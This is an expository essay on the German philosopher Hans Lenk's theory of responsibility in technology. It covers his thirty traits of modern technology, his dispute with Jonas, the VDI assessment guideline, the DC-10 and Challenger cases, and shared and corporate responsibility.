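# Hans Lenk's "Global TechnoScience and Responsibility" and his English-language writing on technology and humanity

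## The 2007 book and Lenk's other writing in English

Hans Lenk (1935–2024) was a German philosopher of science and technology. In much of his work, he asked who is responsible for what a large technological system does when many people design and run it and none of them controls the result. He wrote most of his answer in German. His work in English consists of the book *Global TechnoScience and Responsibility* (2007), a second book from 2019, and a series of papers and reference articles from the 1990s to 2022. "Technoscience" means science and technology so intertwined that nobody can cleanly separate research from application.

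Lenk studied mathematics, philosophy and sport science, and won an Olympic gold medal in the German rowing eight at Rome in 1960. He was a full professor at the University of Karlsruhe from 1969 to 2003. He worked first on logic and the philosophy of science, and later turned to technology and applied ethics. He was president of the International Institute of Philosophy in Paris from 2005 to 2008 and died in Karlsruhe on 30 July 2024.

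Karlsruhe is the oldest technical university in Germany, and after the Second World War its philosopher Simon Moser taught seminars on technology with colleagues from other departments. Lenk (1999) told this history to foreign readers in *Technological Responsibility and the Humanities; the University of Karlsruhe*. Observers had begun to speak of a "Karlsruhe school", meaning Moser, Ernst Oldemeyer, Günter Ropohl and Lenk. Lenk declined the label because the university had no such institution, and proposals for a research centre on technology had come to nothing since the mid-1950s. The four had more success in the German Engineers Association (Verein Deutscher Ingenieure, VDI). In 1991, after more than a dozen years of committee work, the association published a guideline on technology assessment that they had helped to write. Lenk's taste for typologies and numbered rules may reflect those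 years of drafting with engineers.

### The book

LIT Verlag published the 432-page book, subtitled "Schemes Applied to Human Values, Technology, Creativity and Globalisation", as volume 3 of its series *Philosophy in International Context*. In its description of the book, LIT portrays a 21st century of globalisation and ever-present media networks, in which the information society has become a "systems-technological super-information society". LIT says the book's subjects include social responsibility, ecological policy, planning, risk assessment, decision-making, creativity and the orientation toward achievement. It also lists "systems technocracies", after Lenk's term for the tendency to treat political and human problems as tasks for information and systems technology. LIT ends by demanding that philosophy become systems- and practice-oriented, normative and optimistic again.

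LIT's description gives the book's subjects and attitude but no theses, so the arguments have to come from the papers and should be credited to them. How other philosophers received the book remains unclear. Lenk still listed it among his references in 2022.

Lenk (1997) had already made this demand in *Progress, Values, and Responsibility*, where he wrote "Philosophers to the front!" and gave two examples of what philosophers could do. One was the VDI guideline, which sets out the values at stake in a technical decision, from feasibility and profitability to health, privacy and justice. It is meant to make engineers alert to these values while leaving the decision to them. The other was his own typology of responsibilities. He was modestly optimistic, as he thought that engineers usually act responsibly and that the humanities can help them see conflicts they would otherwise miss.

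### Schemes and interpretive constructs

The word "schemes" in the subtitle comes from the theory of knowledge that Lenk developed from 1978 onwards. The bookseller Bookbot's page *Hans Lenk* calls this theory the "methodological scheme-interpretationist approach" in its blurb for *Scheme Dynamics*, another of his English books. According to the theory, people can grasp reality only through concepts they bring to it, which they use to order and judge it. Lenk called such a concept an interpretive construct. He was a pragmatic realist, holding that we use these constructs to grasp a world we did not invent.

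In 1997, for example, Lenk analysed the notion of technical progress, which people often describe as a single force that drives itself forward. Economists define technical progress as more output for the same or less capital and labour, but by that definition a factory progresses technically if its workers produce more merely because they are in better spirits, which seems wrong. The economist Friedrich von Gottl-Ottlilienfeld had distinguished progress in technological knowledge from progress in the technology people actually use, and the first can happen without the second. Economic and social conditions affect both, and no single cause drives the whole process. Lenk concluded that general, self-propelling progress is an interpretive construct. Anything real that corresponded to it would have to consist of a permanent interaction among all these agents and influences.

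Lenk concluded that because technology comes from human activity, human beings must bear the responsibility for it, even where no one person can bear it all. If progress were instead a natural process with its own dynamic, people could excuse themselves by saying it had carried them along.

Lenk also regards responsibility as an interpretive construct. *Responsibility and Technology* (Lenk and Maring 2002), a paper he wrote with his Karlsruhe colleague Matthias Maring, starts from the difference between saying that someone is responsible and holding someone responsible. If an inspector signs off a repair that nobody carried out, investigators can find the signature but not the responsibility, because responsibility is a relation that somebody asserts between the inspector, the deed, the people it endangers and a standard it falls short of. People ascribe responsibility to themselves as well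 as to others. A general statement such as "she is answerable for the result" also has no specific content until someone supplies it from a job description, the law or morality. One signature can therefore be a breach of duty, an offence and a moral wrong at once, and the three judgments need not agree. Lenk and Maring compare their types of responsibility to the "ideal types" of the sociologist Max Weber, which are models that a theorist makes more distinct than they are in reality in order to analyse cases where they overlap.

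In 2022 Lenk responded to the worry that this makes responsibility arbitrary. He said that attributions of responsibility have considerable social reality because they rest on norms, some of them binding and backed by sanctions. This explains why the attributions have force, but not why any of them is correct. Lenk gave a counterexample himself when he remarked that the Mafia has a very strict code of conduct. To criticise such a code, he needs a standard that holds regardless of what a group enforces. He had one in universal moral responsibility, which binds anyone in the same situation, but the theory of constructs does not provide it, because the theory only describes what people do when they hold someone responsible.

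### The English papers in order

Lenk had published on responsibility in English by 1990, when he and Maring wrote about land use. Four papers in the journal of the Society for Philosophy and Technology form the core of his English work. The 1997 paper on progress is the first half of a conference talk. In *Distributability Problems and Challenges to the Future Resolution of Responsibility Conflicts*, Lenk (1998) then asked how responsibility divides among the members of a firm and among strangers whose separate acts add up to one harm. *Advances in the Philosophy of Technology* (1998), the second half of the conference talk, appeared that autumn and lists thirty traits of modern technology. His 1999 paper on Karlsruhe closed the conference proceedings.

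"Responsibility and Technology" exists in two versions, a chapter in a 2001 Routledge collection and the journal article of 2002. It is the fullest statement of the theory in English and the best place to start. Two more joint papers by Lenk and Maring are similar in content. *Problems of Responsibility in and for Technology* opens with almost the same sentences, and *Types of Responsibility and Responsibility Conflicts in Science and Technology* deals with engineers' codes of ethics. The entry *Responsibility*, subtitled "German Perspectives", followed in 2005 in an encyclopedia of science, technology and ethics edited by Carl Mitcham. Lenk cited it in 2022 as his work alone.

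Lenk's late work puts more weight on ecology. *Not a Long Way to Concrete Humanity?* (Lenk, 2019) returns to the idea he had long placed at the top of his ethics, humane regard for the actual people affected in a situation. According to its publisher, the 340-page book extends that regard to other species and ecosystems and argues for a "meta-responsibility", a duty to widen the circle of what we take responsibility for. His last English statement of the theory, "Responsibility in Science: The Philosophical View", is the first chapter in Mieg's open-access volume *The Responsibility of Science* (2022). The chapter ends with fifteen theses that Lenk drafted between 1996 and 1998.

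The listed works overlap in content. Ten working hypotheses on dividing responsibility inside organisations appear in the 1998 paper under Lenk's name alone and again, nearly word for word, in the 2002 paper with Maring. Both papers also include a story about wine-growers who each pour water into a barrel meant as a gift for a vicar. The repetition helps readers because when a passage is cramped in one version, another version often explains it.

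### How Lenk writes for readers abroad

Lenk relies heavily on diagrams. His 1997 paper has three branching charts, covering responsibility for actions, for roles and for moral matters. He conceded that the first is not self-explanatory but said he would assume that "the thrust is generally clear", and he did the same with the second. He gave a real comment only on the third, explaining that moral responsibility is universal and does not shrink when more people share it. He also printed the VDI's values "without comment", and in the autumn of 1998 he left the connections among his thirty traits to "future studies".

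For example, a note in the first chart of 1997 places preventive responsibility under three headings at once: particular actions, omissions and long-range activities. The chart doesn't make clear whether preventing harm is a separate duty or an aspect of the other three. In 2022 Lenk explained that prevention combines responsibility for what one does with responsibility for what one omits, and that it is the everyday work of a test engineer. One such sentence in 1997 would have settled the question. Lenk and Maring had already filled many such gaps in 2002. Their charts from that year come with several pages of prose, in which an engineer who designs a bridge or a dam answers to employer, client and public for its safety and cost.

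Lenk took most of his cases from American industry. One is the crash of a Turkish DC-10 airliner near Paris in 1974. Two years earlier, three inspectors at the Douglas plant in Long Beach, California, had approved modifications to the lock of its cargo door, although nobody had done the work. Another is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded 73 seconds after take-off in 1986, killing seven astronauts. Engineers at the rocket maker Morton Thiokol had warned the day before that a rubber sealing ring could break in the cold. Lenk relates that Robert Lund, who had backed them, gave in after a senior colleague told him, "Take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat."

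These stories are easy to follow and explain the problem better than the charts do, but Lenk uses them more to raise questions than to answer them. He asks whether everybody was responsible for the Challenger disaster, or NASA alone, or each person to some degree, and if so to what degree. Neither the 1998 paper nor the 2002 one answers this for Lund or his superior. In 1997 Lenk introduced the DC-10 case to demonstrate how to apply his schemes, but he did not say where the inspectors belong in the charts. The 2002 version does so briefly, using a false approval stamp as an example of indirect moral responsibility, which people bear when their act leads to harm later and in combination with the acts of others.

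Lenk also borrowed from American authors. The first four of his rules for conflicts between responsibilities come from *Persons, Rights, and Corporations* (1985) by the business ethicist Patricia Werhane, and they put individual moral rights ahead of utility. English-speaking readers in business ethics would have known the source. Lenk gives the page reference but does not repeat the argument for this ranking, so a utilitarian, who would dispute it, will find no defense of it in his papers.

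Lenk also responds to the American philosopher Peter French, who argued in *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984) that people are morally responsible for some effects they did not intend, if they knew or should have known those effects would occur. French extended this to harm that comes about through other people's acts, provided the first person was willing to have it happen. Lenk countered with Paul Thompson's proposal that imposing a risk is itself an act, so a person without an excuse is responsible for imposing it, whether or not they were willing to have the harm happen.

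The difference matters for the DC-10. The inspectors exposed passengers to a risk, but they could hardly have known that a crash would occur, and nothing suggests they were willing to have one. Thompson's account therefore applies to them easily, while French's applies only with difficulty. Lenk saw that Thompson claimed this kind of advantage, and he doubted whether French's criterion is a moral one, even if it could serve for legal compensation. He left the dispute undecided and turned to legal sanctions and financial incentives. This discussion is still the closest he comes in these papers to a sustained argument with an opponent.

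Lenk was less combative toward his own tradition. The encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* presents its scheme as "the consensus of an extended tradition" that runs from Leibniz, Kant, Hegel and Marx to Jürgen Habermas and Niklas Luhmann. Habermas and Luhmann, however, were opponents, and the entry itself sets critical theory "versus" systems theory. The charts and much of the wording come from Lenk and Maring's own paper, and the entry credits the two of them, in the third person, with having worked to synthesise the tradition. It gives newcomers a clear overview in a few pages, but they cannot tell from it which parts other German philosophers would have accepted.

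The entry covers Hans Jonas's concern about nuclear weapons and genetic engineering but leaves out his disagreement with Lenk. Jonas, whose book *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) made the subject of responsibility famous, first held that responsibility for those who depend on our power should replace the older idea of answering for one's own deeds. Lenk recalled in 2022 that he had objected to this in discussion, and that Jonas then agreed that the older kind must stay and the new one be added to it.

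## Globalized science and technology as a new moral situation

Lenk believed that modern technology had created a moral situation for which older ethics had not prepared people. To argue this he had to describe modern technology, and he thought earlier philosophers had gone wrong by looking for its essence. In 1877 Ernst Kapp explained tools as extensions of human organs. Friedrich Dessauer saw technology as the realisation of ideas, and Marx saw it as the way human beings realise themselves by working on nature. In the autumn of 1998 Lenk argued that each of these theories covers one aspect of technology and distorts the rest. He concluded that no single trait defines technology and listed thirty traits instead.

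### Thirty characteristics

Many of the thirty concern processes and information. Industry now depends less on single machines than on procedures such as process control and systems engineering. Engineers test designs in computer models before they build anything, and they assemble products from interchangeable modules. They also search systematically through everything technically possible, so a firm may have a finished solution before anyone has the problem, and must then find or create a need for it. This weakens the common defence that new products only meet a demand.

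Other traits concern how technical systems interlock across the world. Networks join distant teams in one project, and technical systems reshape the ecosystems and societies around them. Lenk sees in this a trend toward a "mega-world-machine". Historians used to say that what is not in the files is not in the world, which Lenk updates to "what is not in the system is not real".

Machines also become more autonomous. Lenk calls technology "intelligent" when instruments regulate themselves through feedback and make some decisions. "Meta-autonomy" also removes people from designing, building and monitoring machines, so that, in a phrase he takes from Mussgnug, "programs supervise programs". When a program rather than an operator checks a self-regulating valve, it is harder to trace responsibility to a person, whether or not computers can bear responsibility themselves.

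Lenk predicted the rise of systems technocracy in the early 1970s. His German paper on how technological power challenges ethics, *Herausforderung der Ethik durch technologische Macht* (Lenk, 1981), described it as the point where bureaucracy, specialised roles, automation and computers converge. The sociologist Helmut Schelsky had imagined a "technical state" in which experts run the government and little is left of politics. Lenk treated that as an extreme model. He worried more about personal data, because an administration that combines all its records on a person could use them to control that person. By 1998 he conceded that systems technology might partly solve some of the problems people hand over to it.

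The traits that concern risk arise because systems are interlocked. Tightly linked systems fail together, as when a blackout hits a whole metropolitan area. People cannot perceive some dangers, such as radioactivity. Large systems also multiply the consequences of both failure and success.

The thirtieth entry is that individuals can hardly bear responsibility for such systems. Unlike modularity or miniaturisation, this looks like a result of the other traits. Lenk did not work out the connections, but a plausible one is that interlocking systems spread the effects of an act far, autonomous systems leave fewer people in a position to notice those effects, and people cannot raise an alarm about a danger they cannot perceive. Lenk's pluralism is less strict than it sounds, because he calls the orientation toward processes the most characteristic feature of modern technology, "at least as an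 interpretation".

### Six reasons for a new ethical orientation

In 1997 Lenk gave six reasons why this technology creates a new ethical situation. He stated them very briefly, but the 1981 paper lists ten and often gives the argument behind the later six.

Technology now affects far more people than before. Lenk pointed out in 1981 that these people often have no dealings with those whose actions affect them, which raises the question of what anyone may impose on them. Asking for their consent will not settle the question, because many of them cannot answer and because even a unanimous decision can be unjust, a point on which Lenk agreed with the philosopher Robert Spaemann. He proposed procedures in which trustees speak for people who are absent, the rules stay open to revision, and doubtful cases are decided in favour of those most affected.

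People have also gained the power to ruin natural systems. Lenk's example in 1997 was carbon dioxide. In 1981 it was a dam in Tennessee, which a court had stopped because it would have wiped out a species of small fish that lived nowhere else. Lenk found it obvious that a species has a stronger claim to survive than individual animals do, but he admitted that ethics offered no ready explanation for this.

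The third reason is that human beings have themselves become objects of technology, through drugs, mass suggestion and, potentially, genetic engineering. The fourth is systems technocracy, which threatens privacy. The fifth is a technocratic attitude that Lenk found in a remark by the physicist Edward Teller.

Finally, people have acquired responsibility for future generations, ecosystems and species. Lenk asked in 1981 why Germany should not have a federal commissioner for the interests of later generations. But he did not accept an absolute ban on imposing risks on them. Spaemann had argued that the state must prevent nuclear power stations from operating, because the living have no right to use their own values as the measure of what they leave behind. Lenk answered that this standard would also have ruled out road traffic, and that an energy shortage would harm later generations too.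 The living can only estimate what their descendants will want and include that estimate when they weigh the options.

Some of the six reasons describe newer developments than others. Propaganda is old, and the two reasons about technocracy concern institutions and attitudes more than new powers. The best argument that the moral situation is new is that people can now do irreversible damage on a large scale. Lenk made this point most firmly in 1981, when he said that human beings had never before been able to destroy all life in an ecosystem or even on the planet.

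### "Can implies ought"

Teller, who led the development of the hydrogen bomb, told the magazine *Bild der Wissenschaft* in 1975 that scientists should set no limits on applying their knowledge: "Whatever you understand, you should also apply." Lenk took this as a reversal of Kant's principle that "ought implies can", which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Teller's rule makes ability a source of duty, so that "can implies ought".

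The reversed principle does not follow from Kant's, any more than "all animals are dogs" follows from "all dogs are animals". Taken literally, it also imposes contradictory duties, because a government that can either drop a bomb or refrain would have a duty to do both.

Lenk traced the slogan to the planning theorist Hasan Ozbekhan, who offered it as a description of technical progress in which people are so fascinated by whatever becomes feasible that they feel they ought to do it. Lenk thought the moon landing fitted this description, but he denied that it held in general, since on average only about 5% of patents reach production. That figure refutes the claim that everything feasible gets made, but it is poor evidence of moral restraint, because an invention can fail simply for lack of buyers. Lenk also mentions two more relevant cases, the American government's decision against a supersonic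 airliner and the moratorium on dangerous genetic research that molecular biologists agreed to at Asilomar. He considered both decisions provisional.

Lenk warned against restricting inventiveness too far, because humanity had come to depend on technical progress. He did not want to replace Teller's rule with a general suspicion of invention.

### The argument and the dispute with Jonas

Lenk never set out his argument in numbered steps, but it has roughly this form:

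1. Human technological power has grown enormously.
2. Its effects cross borders and reach further into the future than anyone can foresee.
3. People formed their moral rules in face-to-face dealings, and those rules do not suffice for acts with such effects.
4. Responsibility must therefore extend to more people, to later generations and to nature, and groups must bear it as well as individuals.

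Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, though Lenk himself makes it less dramatic by remarking that people could always misuse a knife. But the effects now reach further, and the risk is greater and includes the self-destruction of humankind.

For the second premise, Lenk points to harms that accumulate. Several pollutants may each stay below the harmful level but exceed it together, and then nobody can identify a single polluter as the cause. Lenk also unintentionally illustrated the limits of foresight. In 1981 he dismissed Hans Jonas's warning about a greenhouse effect and melting polar ice as considerably overdramatised for the time being, and said that anyone who had flown over the Arctic would find it hard to believe that human heat production could matter. Direct heat is a small factor, but he had dismissed the greenhouse effect as well. In 1997 he cited carbon dioxide as a problem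 everyone had heard of.

The third premise could mean that feelings do not restrain people at a distance, so that someone who could never kill with bare hands may still press a button that kills thousands. The rule against killing already covers that act, but people need help keeping it. The premise could also mean that the rules have gaps, since "love your neighbour" does not settle what anyone owes to people who will live in three hundred years. Lenk does not separate the two problems, though only the gaps call for new rules. Either way, his remedy is fairly modest. Following Hans Sachsse, an industrial chemist who turned to philosophy, he held that the basic principles of the good may stay the same while the rules for applying them change.

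The argument is weakest in the step to its conclusion. Ignorance of the consequences normally reduces a person's responsibility, and Lenk agreed in 1997 that nobody bears full moral responsibility for harm that nobody could have foreseen. His second premise therefore seems to count against his conclusion. The philosopher Hermann Lübbe raised a similar objection, arguing that scientists cannot be responsible for all the side effects of progress because responsibility cannot extend beyond the power to act.

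Lenk could answer by separating blame from precaution. Engineers who could not have foreseen a particular accident do not deserve blame for it, but they know that large systems produce accidents, so they have a duty to estimate likely harm and avert it where they can. This answer works, but it limits the extended duty to harm that somebody can estimate and avert.

The idea of such a duty owes much to Jonas, who stated his argument more cautiously in *The concept of responsibility* (1981) than Lenk did. He argued that technological power has changed the nature and scope of human action, and that an ethics must match the kinds of action it governs, so we must review ethical theory and revise it if necessary. He added that actions now have an unprecedented causal reach into the future, which moves responsibility to the centre of ethics for the first time.

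Jonas first wanted to replace the old kind of responsibility with a new one, modeled on the care that parents owe an infant before they have done anything to it. Lenk objected in 1981 that ethics needs both kinds, a strict, narrow concept and a wider one. For example, the operators of a chemical plant should look after the river beside it, but if they poison the river, they must also answer for that, and care alone does not explain why. According to Lenk, Jonas later conceded the point.

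Lenk also thought that Jonas overstated how new his ethics was. Kant had already demanded that people treat humanity as an end in itself, and Lenk saw no difficulty in extending this to future humanity. Albert Schweitzer had extended ethics to all living things with his "reverence for life". Jonas held that only living things can be objects of responsibility, but Lenk asked why people should not also be responsible for a landscape.

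Lenk noticed that Jonas, like Teller, reverses Kant's principle by deriving duty from power. But Jonas's duty is the opposite of Teller's duty to do what we are able to do, because it requires us to look after what we are able to harm.

### Technology as fate

Lenk claims that human beings must answer for technology because they make it. This is hard to reconcile with his remark, published a year later under the thirtieth characteristic, that technology "appears to take on the characteristic of a fate or destiny".

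The word "appears" removes the outright contradiction, and the 1981 paper explains why it appears so. The more advanced a technical field is, the faster it seems to advance, partly because of its own internal development. To those involved it looks like a train that drives itself, and they stop recognising their share of the responsibility. Lenk warned scientists and engineers not to disclaim responsibility with slogans about historical fate. In his other 1998 paper he repeated that any technical action is a social action, open to moral judgment.

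But there is some truth in the appearance that technology is beyond our control. A single engineer cannot change the course of a world industry, and Lenk and Maring observed that individual actions seem to disappear behind collective ones. Lenk also believed that humanity could not free itself from technical progress without causing catastrophes. If stopping is not possible, then by Kant's principle that ought implies can, nobody has a duty to stop. There may still be a duty to steer, but it requires somebody who can, such as a legislature, a firm or a profession. Lenk conceded in 1998 that large areas of technical development "seem to evade responsible decision-making". His claim that people made technology explains why they should answer for it, but not whether they are organised to do so.

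### The engineers' guideline

The German engineers' association (VDI) tried to give its profession some of this ability with its 1991 guideline on technology assessment, VDI 3780. The guideline sorts values into groups. The group names below come from the German-English edition, *Technikbewertung* (2000), and the examples come from the list Lenk published in 1997.

| Group of values | Examples |
|---|---|
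| Functionality | feasibility, reliability, durability |
| Economy | profitability, security and growth of the firm |
| Prosperity | full employment, distributive justice |
| Safety | freedom from injury, survival of humankind |
| Health | physical and mental well-being, life expectancy |
| Environmental quality | protection of species, saving of resources, low emissions |
| Personality development and societal quality | privacy, freedom of opinion, participation |

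Several of Lenk's six reasons reappear here as values, including privacy and the protection of species. He does not list future generations by name, but he does list two closely related values, the survival of humankind and the saving of resources.

The guideline also defines terms for how values relate to each other. Lehrerfortbildung BW's *Begriffsbestimmungen aus dem Glossar der VDI-Richtlinie*, a handout for teachers in Baden-Württemberg, reproduces the definitions in lightly edited form. Two goals compete if pursuing one makes the other harder to achieve, and they are indifferent if each can be pursued without impairing the other. A goal can also be a means to another goal. The same terms apply to values. Lenk's example of a conflict is between a private firm's economic efficiency and environmental quality.

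Suppose an engineer has to decide whether a factory should filter its exhaust. The filter lowers emissions but raises costs, so environmental quality competes with profitability. Under VDI's definitions, the engineer also looks for side effects, because an unwanted consequence usually reveals another goal. If the filter's fan is noisy, for example, the neighbours' health also matters. This analysis shows the engineer what is at stake but does not determine whether to install the filter.

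VDI intended this, and its English text, *Technology assessment* (2000), disclaims any "instant prescriptions" for a specific assessment and offers definitions and theoretical foundations for the discussion. Leaving the decision to engineers respects the people who know the case and must answer for it, but two conscientious engineers can follow the guideline and reach opposite decisions about the same filter. Lehrerfortbildung BW points out to teachers that the set of values contains no rule of priority and no moral justification for preferring one value to another. Lenk tried to supply priority rules himself.

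## Responsibility as a relation, and how many people can share it

The German engineers' guideline leaves the decision to engineers, who must then answer for it. Lenk explained what this involves by defining responsibility as a relation among several elements. A person or organisation is responsible for something, to an addressee, before a judging authority, according to a standard, and within a sphere of action.

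The encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* illustrates the places in the relation with a motorist. The driver is responsible to other motorists and pedestrians for stopping at traffic lights. The police or the courts are the judging authority, the traffic laws are the standard, and driving is the sphere of action. One party can fill two places, as when the client who ordered a bridge also judges whether it is good enough.

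According to the entry, the Polish logician I. M. Bochenski first defined responsibility in terms of the logic of relations, in 1947. His relation had only two or three places, for a person, an action and perhaps another person. The extra places are useful because people who disagree about responsibility often have different standards in mind. A driver who passes a crowd of children at the speed limit may satisfy the traffic laws and still be reckless by a moral standard. Bochenski's version cannot express this difference because the driver, the action and the children are the same in both judgments.

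When the standard is moral, the authority is the hardest part of the relation to identify. In 1997 Lenk listed candidates ranging from a parent or a corporation to the ideal of humankind and God. He later admitted that responsibility to an idea remains a metaphor, because an idea cannot call anybody to account. He also doubted that conscience could be the final judge, since it applies a standard that a person must already have.

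### Causing harm and answering for it

Establishing who caused a flood does not settle who is responsible for it. Parents may have to pay for a window that their child broke, and most people would not blame a researcher for causing harm that nobody could have known about. The law sometimes deliberately ties responsibility to causation. In 1998 Lenk cited the European Community's 1985 agreement on product liability, which requires a manufacturer to pay for damage its product causes even if the manufacturer was neither malicious nor careless. Lenk hoped that this would deter firms from selling dangerous products. But it makes a firm liable without showing that the firm did anything morally wrong, so it cannot serve as a general model of responsibility.

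### One false approval, several responsibilities

Lenk's most general type is action responsibility, the responsibility for the results of what one does or fails to do. Lenk and Maring call it a "formal" pattern, whose content has to come from a role, the law or morality. Role responsibility comes with a job, task or office, while universal moral responsibility concerns the well-being of those one's actions affect. Both can apply to the same act.

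The three inspectors in the DC-10 case, who approved work on the cargo door that nobody had done, show how. Each of them is responsible for an action, the false approval, and also for an omission, since an inspector who had looked at the door would have seen that the work was missing. Lenk and Maring themselves say only that the inspectors bear indirect moral responsibility. Their definitions allow a fuller analysis:

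| Place in the relation | Role responsibility | Universal moral responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Someone | the inspector, as holder of the post | the inspector, as anyone who could endanger others in this way |
| Something | checking the work before approving it | the danger that the false approval helped to create |
| Addressee | the employer | the passengers and crew |
| Authority | superiors in the firm | no fixed body |
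| Standard | the rules of the job | the duty not to endanger others |
| Sphere of action | the aircraft plant | any activity that affects other people's well-being |

If the aircraft had never flown again, the inspectors would still have failed in their role, but they would have endangered nobody. If the firm had told them to approve the doors without inspecting them, they might have satisfied their superiors but would still have wronged the passengers. Lenk and Maring hold that following an order does not generally excuse a person. They also hold that people generally cannot delegate moral responsibility along with a task, so the person who gave the order may remain responsible too.

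The types also overlap because keeping a promise or a contract is a moral duty, unless it conflicts with a more important one. An inspector who neglects the job therefore also does something morally wrong. But some role duties have little to do with morality. *Responsibility* gives the example of being on time for an appointment, which mostly keeps an organisation running smoothly.

In 1997 Lenk stressed that the inspectors' approval was only one decisive factor in the crash. Somebody had designed the lock, somebody had failed to modify it, and managers had let a known danger continue. Identifying the inspectors' responsibilities does not settle how much of the responsibility for the deaths each of these people bears.

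### The barrel of water

Lenk introduced this problem with a story that W. A. Jöhr told in 1976. The wine-growers of a village want to thank their vicar with a barrel of wine, and each agrees to contribute two litres of the best wine in his cellar. At the celebration, the vicar's first glass from the barrel contains pure water. Evidently each grower had poured in water and relied on the others to supply the wine.

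Suppose fifty growers together owe the vicar 100 litres. They can make good the loss if each delivers the two litres he promised. If a hundred growers had shared the same gift, each would owe only one. Lenk accepts that compensation can easily be divided in this way.

Lenk held that moral responsibility, by contrast, is "open to sharing" but not divisible, so several people can each bear it in full. Each grower broke his word and deceived a man he meant to honour, and forty-nine others doing the same does not excuse him. Each would have done just as much wrong if there had been a hundred growers.

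This is easy to accept for each grower's own broken promise, but harder for the ruined gift, because no single grower made the difference. If one of them had been honest, the barrel would have held two litres of wine and 98 litres of water, and the gift would still have been ruined. Lenk's test for omissions is that a failure to act causes damage if acting would have prevented it. (He calls such a failure "causally sufficient", though the usual word would be "necessary".) By this test no individual grower ruined the gift, although all fifty together plainly did.

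Lenk therefore bases responsibility on participation instead. On his view, people who take part in a joint action bear co-responsibility for its outcome, even if it would have turned out the same without them. He opposes what he calls "Large Committee Irresponsibility", the idea that each member of a committee becomes less responsible as the committee grows. If that idea were right, people planning something harmful could make themselves nearly blameless by inviting enough others to join. This is a good reason to reject the idea, but it does not explain why participation makes someone responsible. Lenk and Maring say only that the persistence of co-responsibility is "intuitively justified".

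### More power, more responsibility

Lenk also held that co-responsibility grows with a person's power, knowledge and central position. A chief executive bears more of it than a clerk in the same firm, and someone who cannot influence the outcome bears none. By 1998 he and Earl MacCormac, a former science adviser of North Carolina, had set out to make this precise with mathematical methods, though the paper contains no worked example. One method was graph theory, which can represent an organisation as points joined by lines and measure how central each point is. Another was Thomas Saaty's Analytic Hierarchy Process, which Lenk describes as separating levels of power in public decisions.

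The two claims are compatible in simple cases. Suppose one of the fifty growers is a cellar master who tastes every jug before its owner empties it into the barrel. He knows about the fraud and could stop it, so he is more responsible than the others. But this does not reduce the others' responsibility, because the growers are not dividing a fixed quantity among themselves. Lenk and Maring therefore prefer comparisons to percentages. We can say that the cellar master is more responsible than his neighbour, but not that he bears 30% of the responsibility and his neighbour 1%.

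The difficulty arises when adding participants reduces each person's influence. Lenk wrote in 1998 that everyone in a system is co-responsible "in proportion to their practical influence". One member's vote often matters on a board of five that decides by majority, but hardly ever on a board of five hundred. If responsibility is proportional to influence, each member of the larger board bears much less of it, which is the dilution Lenk had ruled out. He admitted that "there is still much work to be done" to combine the two claims. In 2002 Lenk and Maring restated both without combining them.

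One solution would be to give up strict proportionality. Everyone who knowingly takes part would bear a minimum of responsibility, however many others are involved, and those with more power or knowledge would bear more. This keeps most of what Lenk wanted, but it doesn't settle how large the minimum should be. If it is tiny, members of a large committee can again use their numbers as an excuse, and if it is large, a clerk who stamped one form may bear nearly as much responsibility as the director who planned the whole thing.

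It also helps that committee members can object, ask for evidence or refuse to take part, as well as vote. Lenk and Maring suggest measures that make this easier, such as consulting outside experts, setting up an office of internal control, or officially appointing someone to argue against the majority. In Lenk's view, these measures also make individual members more responsible, because they give each member more power to prevent a bad decision.

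### Can a company be responsible?

Some philosophers hold that only human beings can bear moral responsibility, so "the company is to blame" must be shorthand for blaming certain people in it. Peter French held that a corporation is a moral person. Lenk took a position between these two, arguing that a corporation has a moral responsibility of its own but isn't a person, and that its responsibility never replaces that of its members.

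According to Lenk, corporations act intentionally in a "secondary sense". A firm's decision to sell an aircraft exists only because people follow rules about who may decide and sign for the firm. Lenk calls this a level of "social fiction", but says the consequences are as real as those of a person's actions. His examples of corporate moral responsibility are the management of Convair and Air New Zealand. Convair was the subcontractor that built the DC-10's fuselage, and an Air New Zealand airliner crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica.

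Lenk claims that corporate responsibility cannot be fully reduced to that of individuals, but he gives little argument for this. He does mention one fact that supports it, which is that in a complex organisation the person who makes a decision is often not the one who carries it out. The person deciding may not know how others will carry out the decision, and those carrying it out may not know why it was made. The firm has then both decided and acted, although no single member has done both. An individualist could reply that each member is still responsible for what he or she knew and did, and that the firm has no responsibility beyond theirs. Lenk would have to show that it does in at least some cases, and he doesn't analyse any case closely enough to do so.

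Lenk also hesitates about what kind of responsibility this is, writing that corporations have a moral responsibility "or a responsibility that is analogous to a moral one". French would accept only the first description, but an individualist could accept the second. If the responsibility is only analogous to a moral one, the disagreement with individualism is largely about words.

Lenk's practical advice is to hold the organisation responsible toward outsiders first, then work out who inside it was responsible for what. The victims of a crash can then make a claim against the manufacturer without first finding the guilty inspector. Without the second step, employees could avoid responsibility by blaming the firm.

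### Harm from harmless contributions

Unlike the wine-growers, who had agreed on a common gift, firms that pollute the same river usually have no agreement, and each may keep within the law. Lenk's example of such harm is the death of European forests from acid rain and erosion. The polluters' contributions may simply add up, or they may interact and make each other more harmful. Both cases are hard to deal with in law because a polluter is usually not liable for emissions below the permitted limit.

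Lenk discussed a legal principle that he says has applied in Japan since the case of Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning. Under it, courts infer each polluter's contribution statistically from the polluters in the vicinity, and a firm can escape liability only by proving that its emissions are not harmful. Normally the victims would have to prove harm. Lenk liked the reversal because authorities can apply it and because it gives firms a reason to pollute less. But he objected that being near the damage does not prove that a firm caused it.

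Reversing the burden of proof also fails when each contribution is harmless on its own. Suppose a river can absorb five units of a chemical a day and ten factories each discharge one unit. Each factory can prove that its one unit would do no damage by itself, so all ten meet the burden of proof even though their combined discharge kills the fish.

Lenk therefore considered treating all the relevant firms in a region as a single corporation. Victims could sue any of them for the whole damage without having to trace it to a particular factory, and the firms would bargain among themselves over who pays what. Lenk was not sure this made sense as a general rule, since it could make a careful firm pay for a careless one. He also warned that a common liability fund can become a social trap, in which people who each pursue their own interest end up worse off together. If the fund pays for everything,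 no firm gains much by being careful. He suggested charging firms higher premiums for greater hazards.

All of this concerns compensation, which Lenk thinks is the easier part. His emphasis on knowledge gives at least a partial answer about moral responsibility. A factory manager who knows about the other nine discharges also knows that one more unit is not harmless in that river, and so is in a different moral position from a manager who has no way of knowing about them.

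### Are scientists overburdened?

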